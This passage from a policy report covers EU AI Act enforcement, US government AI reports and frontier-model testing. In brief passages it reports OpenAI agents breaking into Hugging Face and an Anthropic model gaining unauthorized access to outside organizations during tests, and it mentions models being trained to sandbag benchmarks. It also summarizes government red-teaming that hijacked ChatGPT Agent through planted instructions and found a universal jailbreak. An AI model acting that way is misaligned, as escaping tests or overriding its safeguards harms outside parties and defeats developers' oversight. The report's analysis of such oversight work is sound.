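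The AI Act bans several kinds of social scoring, while the published guidelines listed citizen scoring only as a critical concern. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in 2019 that other members had removed the term "red lines" for uses that should never be allowed, such as state scoring of citizens.

### A code that the Act ordered

Neither the guidelines nor the 2021 proposal had separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added brief ones after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms specific to such models), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Under the Act, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, is to have a code of practice drawn up to fill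 in the details.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the Code for nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. They published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

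In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led work on that chapter said they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would be covered. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to update it.

Companies that sign the Code get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

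Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) doesn't guarantee that a company is safe from enforcement, because the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act gave companies more protection, presuming that those that met its conditions had used reasonable care. The AI Act reserves that kind of presumption for companies that follow official European technical standards. Developers may rely on the Code until such standards exist.

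### The safety chapter, step by step

A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. The framework must set out the developer's risk tiers, the safeguards needed at each tier, and an estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also name trigger points, such as an amount of computing used in training, at which the developer will run lighter tests. The developer must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

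Before release, the developer goes through a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others.
2. It analyzes each risk. This means testing the model, working out how harm could come about, estimating the risk, and gathering outside evidence such as records of past incidents.
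3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its own framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or tightens security and starts again from the first step.

The developer then reports to the AI Office on what it did. After release, it monitors the model and reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks are no longer acceptable. Any update needs a log of what changed and why.

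The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The Code's incident reporting is also broader than California's. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face hack would be much harder to leave unreported.

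The third step is the weak point, because each developer writes the criteria its own model must pass. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which limits this freedom somewhat. The AI Office will see all the signatories' frameworks and can ask why one developer tolerates a risk that another does not. But comparing frameworks will help less if the leading developers all loosen their criteria together.

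### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission page later listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Anthropic. Most of the 21 are small or don't develop frontier models, so the number matters less than who signed. The list includes most leading American developers but no Chinese ones.

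xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that the rules would hold back the development and use of advanced models in Europe.

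Meta must still comply with the AI Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Like every developer of general-purpose models on the EU market, it must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For any model with systemic risk, it must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. By not signing, it loses a ready-made way to prove that it meets these obligations. A Commission spokesperson called the Code a "solid benchmark" and warned that companies using other methods might face closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

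A company that rejects the Code therefore has to show in its own way that it complies with the AI Act, and the regulator will probably judge its case against the Code anyway. This gives the Code more force than ordinary guidance, though a company can use different, equally effective measures without breaking any rule.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Cornelißen (2026) describes four of its enforcement powers in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, and so far the Commission has publicly used only the first.

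| Power | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | No formal evaluation announced |
| Article 93 | Order fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced, though a spokesperson raised the possibility |
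| Article 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Recipients can't safely ignore the questions, because the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer as well as for breaking the main rules.

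The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Meta has received the extra scrutiny that companies were warned about if they refused to sign the code.

Attention soon moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole Code. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. On September 11, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order". The Commission made its threat of a recall in the same briefing.

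In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November, the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

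Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The Commission's side can reasonably reply that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and that a test arguably becomes a real-world test when it ends inside another company's computers. It can also reply that a developer may have been testing a model already on sale, which the exemption doesn't cover.

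The Code would be clearer, because its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout development, including before release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, not for breaking the Code. If a court accepted the lawyers' reading, OpenAI and Anthropic could have broken promises in the Code without being fined.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to go much further. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 joined the safety staff, the total would be 78, fewer than the 100 that the experts behind the safety chapter had requested for the safety unit alone.

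The same experts also asked for a whistleblower channel, and the Commission has since opened one. In an open letter to EU leaders, three research and advocacy groups call for the Commission to also build the capacity to verify what developers declare. For now, the Commission relies largely on the companies for information about risks inside them.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which draw most on the 2019 guidelines, are still not binding. They mostly require results, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leave the details to technical standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply. Without one, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to guess how accurate the ranking must be and how to prove it.

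The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. In September 2025 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed delaying the Act but stressed that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the new start date to the readiness of the standards.

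Legislators then fixed the dates in an amending law, the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the main high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2, 2028. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) notes that high-risk systems already on the market can stay there without new certification unless their design changes significantly. The firm with the ranking software therefore has a reason to start selling it before the duties apply and to put off any significant redesign.

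The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models. The Code already supplied the detail those rules lacked, and this seems to have protected them, whereas the standards needed for the high-risk duties were late.

### Does the order matter?

If the new date holds, the first enforceable high-risk duties will apply more than eight and a half years after the ethics guidelines were published. For the Code, enforcement powers began less than thirteen months after publication. Companies had reason to take the Code seriously because they knew which duty it explained and when fines would become possible. Anyone reading the guidelines in 2019 could only guess whether a law would follow.

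The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guidelines. The Code's safety chapter applies to a handful of rich developers, several of which had published safety frameworks before the experts started writing. The high-risk duties will apply to far more companies, many of which have never had to document an AI system. A code for those companies would probably have taken longer too.

The 2019 group wrote before the Act, so its members could propose any subject. Their list helped to decide what the law would cover, although environmental harm was largely dropped. The Code's drafters had to stay within duties that legislators had already agreed, and wrote that they had faced "challenging legal constraints". They could explain in detail how to assess a dangerous model, but they couldn't close the gap that may leave pre-release testing outside the Act.

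## Reports that produced no rule

Europe's code of practice explains a specific legal duty. American officials have also ordered AI documents that were tied to no legal duty, or whose legal duty ended before anyone could enforce it. One is an action plan that the State Department bought from a small company. Three others came out of Executive Order 14110, the AI safety order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

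### The plan the State Department bought

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI startup, began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. By their account, many officials agreed the risks were serious but told them another team was responsible. Time's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* reports that they eventually found a willing listener in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The brothers' four-person company, Gladstone AI, won the $250,000 contract.

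*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from three governments, security experts, people at cloud companies, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government tried to find flaws in the recommendations.

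Gladstone's interviews can show what insiders worry about, but not how many of them worry, because Gladstone chose whom to interview and protected its sources. It asked experts at the developers to estimate privately the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but that was the most likely outcome even if the 20% estimate was right.

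Harris and colleagues proposed that, in the first one to three years, the executive branch set interim safeguards for developers, create an "AI Observatory" to follow the technology, and tighten export controls on chips. Agencies would meanwhile write contingency plans for AI incidents and fund safety research. After about four years, Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development, and would add civil and criminal liability. An international agency would then check that other countries followed similar rules.

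The plan would base its licensing thresholds on a "breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. Contingency planners would first say how much warning they need, and the regulator would then limit computing power so that nobody could catch up faster than that. As an illustration, Harris and colleagues worked out rules under which matching GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would take at least eighteen months on worst-case assumptions.

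Many readers took the plan's example numbers as proposals. One of the plan's authors, replying to the essay *On the Gladstone Report*, wrote that every number was only an example and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. The essayist, who had thought the numbers too aggressive, answered that people would treat them as proposals anyway. A commenter made a more basic objection, that legal limits on computing power would push researchers to use it more efficiently, so the limits would steadily become a worse measure of danger.

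### How officials responded

Gladstone delivered the plan to the State Department on February 26, 2024, and published it two weeks later. A disclaimer on its first page said that the authors' views did not reflect those of the department or the government, and an official repeated this to CNN. In June the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" that it and other agencies "may reference". This noncommittal statement counts as a mention, the lowest level of uptake.

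Outside experts were divided. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, found "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Greg Allen of CSIS, a Washington policy institute, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a certain size. Its policy was to require extra reporting and monitoring for large runs.

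The plan may still have served the bureau's purpose, which was to get help with one narrow decision. The State Department didn't answer Time's question about how that decision turned out. If officials read the plan and began monitoring AI, the $250,000 was arguably well spent, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

The bureau couldn't have carried out the main proposals in any case. It has no power to license AI developers in the United States, and most of the plan was addressed to the White House, Congress or agencies that didn't exist. The plan also arrived late. Between the bureau's call for bids and the plan's delivery, ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that officials who used to take the risks seriously had become polarized. Biden had also issued his own order. When reporters asked about Gladstone's plan, a White House spokesperson praised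 Biden's order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

### Later measures that resemble the plan

Gladstone did much of the citing itself. In June 2024 it condensed the plan into a guide for Congress, which recommended hearings on licensing and liability. According to the company's announcement (Gladstone AI, 2024), the guide also pointed out how the plan aligned with legislation that others had already proposed, but this overlap can't show that the plan influenced those bills. The announcement quotes Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at Homeland Security, who credits the Gladstone team with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. This may be the best evidence that Gladstone influenced officials, but it concerns briefings that predate the plan.

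Mark Beall, the third author, left to start a political action committee that aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Congress passed no such law that year.

Several later measures look like parts of Gladstone's plan, most obviously the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed its section on testing frontier models for national security risks, and IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* also lists planning for AI incidents. Gladstone had recommended similar measures, but so had many others. The administration's plan contains more than 100 directives, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), so almost any long list of AI policies would overlap with it.

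Gladstone's proposals for chip controls resemble the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips worldwide. But Commerce had restricted such exports to China since October 2022, before Gladstone had its contract. In May 2025 the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Pillsbury (2026) therefore considered the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect, though unenforced.

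In March 2026 the State Department notified Congress that it was creating a Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include cyberattacks, weapons in space and AI, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. The new bureau's work on AI is close to the question that the nonproliferation bureau had asked in 2022. However, ABC Audio's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* (2026) reports that on the same day the White House published a policy framework advising Congress not to create any new agency to regulate AI. The administration had therefore rejected the regulator at the center of Gladstone's plan.

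### What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did

An executive order can direct agencies but can't give them powers that Congress hasn't granted. When Trump revoked Biden's order, its instructions ended, but the documents agencies had already published remained. Three days later, Trump signed a second order directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

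A voluntary document that an agency had already finished, such as the Generative AI Profile, could survive this quite easily, but work that still needed further action from an official was much less likely to survive.

### The reporting rule for large training runs

Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the Commerce Department ninety days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry to assess whether it can support the national defense. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to the companies it had identified. A willful refusal to answer is a crime under the act, so for a short time the federal government did compel AI developers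 to report on their models.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports routine. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) lists the thresholds as training runs of more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters with fast connections that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, at its full theoretical speed, would pass the first threshold in about twelve days.

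Companies would have reported every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months. For example, a developer that decided in February to start a large training run in August would have had to disclose it in its first-quarter report. Commerce would then have asked how the company protected the model from theft and requested the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, finding software flaws or copying itself. The answers would have been confidential, and the proposal gave Commerce no power to stop a training run.

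Commerce argued that the government has to know whether these models exist, work reliably and could be stolen by enemies, because the armed forces and their suppliers will depend on them. Republican critics of the order objected that Congress had written the act for wartime production, and that collecting safety tests from software companies stretched it. Commerce's defense argument fits questions about reliability and theft fairly well, but it is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself.

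The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, fourteen weeks before the change of president. The Republican platform had promised in July to repeal Biden's order, so Commerce knew it might have very little time.

The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left the Defense Production Act in place, so Commerce could still have finished the rule. Instead, the rule is best described as having lapsed without a public decision. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage" months after the revocation. That was probably inertia. A digest of the July 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg mentions the proposal neither among pending rules nor among withdrawn ones. That omission may not mean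 the proposal had left the agenda, because the firm's September 2025 digest also omitted it while it was still listed.

Other governments have since introduced similar duties on their own authority. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold. California's SB 53 requires confidential summaries about as often as Commerce would have required reports, but the summaries don't have to mention planned training runs.

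### Two reports on open-weight models

Biden's order also asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) for advice on open-weight models. NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy and doesn't regulate AI companies. It collected public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, close to its deadline.

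Gladstone's report had already urged the government to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail terms. Edouard Harris argued that a developer can't take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. Allen replied that American law might just move the open-source community to Europe.

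NTIA advised against restricting open models for now. It compared them with the closed models and search engines that people could use anyway, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what evidence would justify acting, and keep the ability to restrict particular models later.

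Within five months, two government-commissioned reports had given nearly opposite advice, so whatever the federal government did next would match one of them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan encourages open models, partly to spread American technology, and lets developers decide whether to release weights. NTIA had recommended the same result for 2024, but the administration reached it on grounds of competition and innovation, and would probably have done so without NTIA's report.

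NTIA's advice not to restrict open models was also easy to follow, because it required nothing of anyone. Its advice to set up a standing system for monitoring the evidence was harder to follow, because that needed staff, money and an agency in charge. The Action Plan's provisions on testing American and foreign frontier models come close to such a system. But when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized the plan for Congress in January 2026, monitoring was not one of its three priorities, which were energy, exports and removing barriers to innovation, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

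### Homeland Security's advice on critical infrastructure

Biden's order produced two documents on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. Their prospects were quite different.

The Department of Homeland Security published the first, a set of safety guidelines for operators that built on the AI RMF, in April 2024. Under the order, the White House then had 240 days to coordinate the agencies that regulate each sector as they took steps to make suitable parts of the guidelines compulsory. The deadline fell in late December 2024, less than four weeks before the revocation. This instruction, which ended with the order, was the closest the AI RMF came to being compulsory across American infrastructure.

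The second and better-known document is the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, from November 2024. The department wrote it with an advisory board that the order had created. The board had more than twenty members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework divides responsibilities among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, cloud providers should watch for suspicious customer activity, developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, and operators such as water companies should tell the public how they use AI.

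All of this was voluntary, so the revocation took away no legal force, but the framework lost the group most likely to promote it. On January 20, 2025, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, which would have included the board's. The framework was then barely two months old, too new for anyone to tell whether operators had changed anything because of it.

Federal work on the subject has outlasted the document. The Action Plan directed Homeland Security to set up a center where infrastructure companies share information about AI threats, and NIST has proposed its own profile on the subject. Neither replaces the document's division of responsibilities. The center, for example, doesn't define a cloud provider's responsibilities to a water company.

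### Why they stopped

The four cases failed for different reasons, and a change of president explains fewer of them than one might expect.

| Document | Power over AI companies | Who had to act next | Deadline for that step | Trump administration's view of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's plan | None at the bureau that bought it | Congress, the White House and agencies not yet created | None | Against a new regulator, in favor of testing models |
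| Reporting rule | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | Commerce | None for the final rule | Revoked the order behind it |
| NTIA's open-weight report | None | The federal government in general | None | Agreed that developers may publish weights |
| Homeland Security framework | None | Companies, if they chose | None | Kept the subject, not the board |

Gladstone's plan made no progress during the ten months when Biden was still president, even though his White House took AI risk seriously. The plan had problems from the start because the agency that commissioned it could not act on it, and nobody else in government had to respond to it, as the president must to an advisory panel's report.

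The reporting rule had nearly everything the plan lacked, including a statute and an agency with staff and experience from a first survey, but it needed perhaps another half year. Deadlines seem to have mattered. Commerce met the ninety-day limit for the survey, then took almost eight months to propose the permanent rule, which had no comparable limit. If Commerce had proposed it in the spring of 2024, the rule would probably have been final before the election. The new administration could still have repealed a final rule, but it would normally have had to propose the repeal, take comments and give its reasons, whereas it could stop a proposed rule by doing nothing.

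Disagreement with the content is the hardest cause to separate from politics. The Trump administration kept most of Biden's required practices for agencies' own AI. It seems to have objected mainly to duties on private companies, and that objection would have led it to drop the reporting rule and the compulsory infrastructure guidelines no matter who had written them.

### Do such reports shape later debate?

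Defenders of such reports argue that they should not be judged by whether they produce a rule, because a report can spread an idea, give it official respectability and leave a detailed proposal for someone to use years later. *On the Gladstone Report* makes a modest version of this argument, saying that the plan would do good if its government backing helped newcomers take the risks seriously, although it would not convince an informed skeptic.

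The defenders' best case is Biden's order, which set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047 had the same number when Wiener introduced it about three months later, and so do SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. European legislators settled on 10^25 at around the same time, so 10^26 wasn't the only obvious choice. The federal number therefore probably survived in state laws after the order was gone. But the credit belongs to the order rather than to Commerce's proposed rule, which was published only after the California legislature had passed SB 1047.

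Gladstone's plan does less well on this test. Its most distinctive ideas, the breakout timeline and the method for turning it into licensing thresholds, do not appear in the California, New York or European laws. Its more general idea, that a regulator should approve powerful models, has become more respectable. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But Anthropic could easily have influenced Gladstone instead. Gladstone interviewed people at Anthropic, and its bibliography cites the July 2023 Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for testing and auditing of powerful models.

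The same analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology criticizes an OpenAI proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who should do the assessing. Gladstone had tried to work out the thresholds in 2024. If reports shaped debate as reliably as their defenders suggest, OpenAI's proposal would probably have started from that attempt or explained what was wrong with it.

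## Government testing of frontier models

Executive Order 14110 also led the government to start testing frontier models, and the testing continued after the order ended. An office at NIST drafted guidance on preventing misuse of the most capable models and signed agreements to test them before release. The guidance was never finalized after its second draft, but the agreements now cover five companies, up from two. Neither the guidance nor the agreements gave the government power over releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless forced Anthropic to take two models offline, using a letter based on export law.

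### Draft guidance and the first agreements

Biden's executive order told NIST to help developers test "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security or public health. In response, the US AI Safety Institute produced NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

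AI 800-1 has seven objectives, roughly in the order of a model's life. A developer should anticipate how people could misuse the model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure it is under control before releasing the model. After release, the developer should watch for misuse and be open about what it has done. For example, a developer planning a larger model might use its current model to estimate whether the new one could write working attack code, and decide before training how closely to guard the weights.

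The institute published the first draft in July 2024 and the second on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. NIST (2025) accepted comments on the second draft until March 15 but doesn't appear to have issued a final version. As with Commerce's reporting rule, the new administration could just leave it unfinished.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk reported that it renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements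 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model can design an attack if it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from several agencies taking part.

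The testing probably survived because both the new administration and the companies wanted it. The administration cared about national security and how American models compared with Chinese ones, and the companies got free help from people with access to classified information. AI 800-1 offered the companies less, since several already had their own misuse policies.

### What the labs report

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other defenses made the flaws unusable. CAISI's testers got around those defenses by adding a hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the agent follows. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites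 where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. American and British government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness as well as that technique.

This is unusually good evidence of practice, because an outsider found a specific problem and the company changed a product. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and neither account describes a finding that delayed a launch. OpenAI would also have wanted to fix a flaw that let strangers into its customers' accounts no matter who found it. A harder test would be whether a company acts on a finding that is expensive to fix, such as one that requires retraining the model.

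The government has published results from far fewer than 40 evaluations. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A year later CAISI released a long comparison unfavorable to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Confidentiality presumably makes companies more willing to hand over unreleased models, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what the companies choose to report.

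### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order sets up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
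3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, according to WSGR Data Advisor. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of those they consult. The order gave them until August 1 to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework for developers.

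The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would presumably stay below the threshold. AI 800-1 also dealt with biological and chemical misuse, and CAISI can still test for those dangers under its own agreements.

The order gives the government no power to stop a launch. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order expressly doesn't authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". If the NSA found something alarming during its 30 days with a model, it could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could decline.

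However, developers can't opt out of the benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA may assess any model and need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The order attaches no penalty to the label, so his objection matters mostly if officials use the label for something else.

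The Congressional Research Service identified other weaknesses. Major developers could refuse to take part, 30 days could be too short to find the risks, and federal computers holding sensitive details about models would attract spies. The order also came with no new money.

### The unpublished framework

An official said on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) suggests that developers, at least, would get to read it.

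The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News checked on September 10, or by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about the framework, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. The second question matters in practice because the British government's testers have examined several American models before release.

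No agency or developer seems to have announced a covered model since. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for government review in June, when the White House was pressing Meta to join them. But the framework didn't exist then, so this doesn't show who uses it now.

**Reasons for secrecy.** The order makes the benchmark classified, and there are good reasons for that. If the test questions were published, attackers could see which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who reviews a model, how long each stage takes, and what a developer can do if it thinks the result is wrong. The White House doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it withholds those parts too.

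The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order because the NSA director both helps set the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the analysis, also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether it chose them properly.

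Liu is right about the structure. The director shares the job of setting the standard with Treasury and CISA, but all of them answer to the same president. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. The centers don't depend on developers for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them. The centers would probably catch technical errors, but I'm less confident that they would resist pressure from their sponsor.

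### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter that imposed the restrictions, and a senior Commerce official later confirmed it to Congress.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

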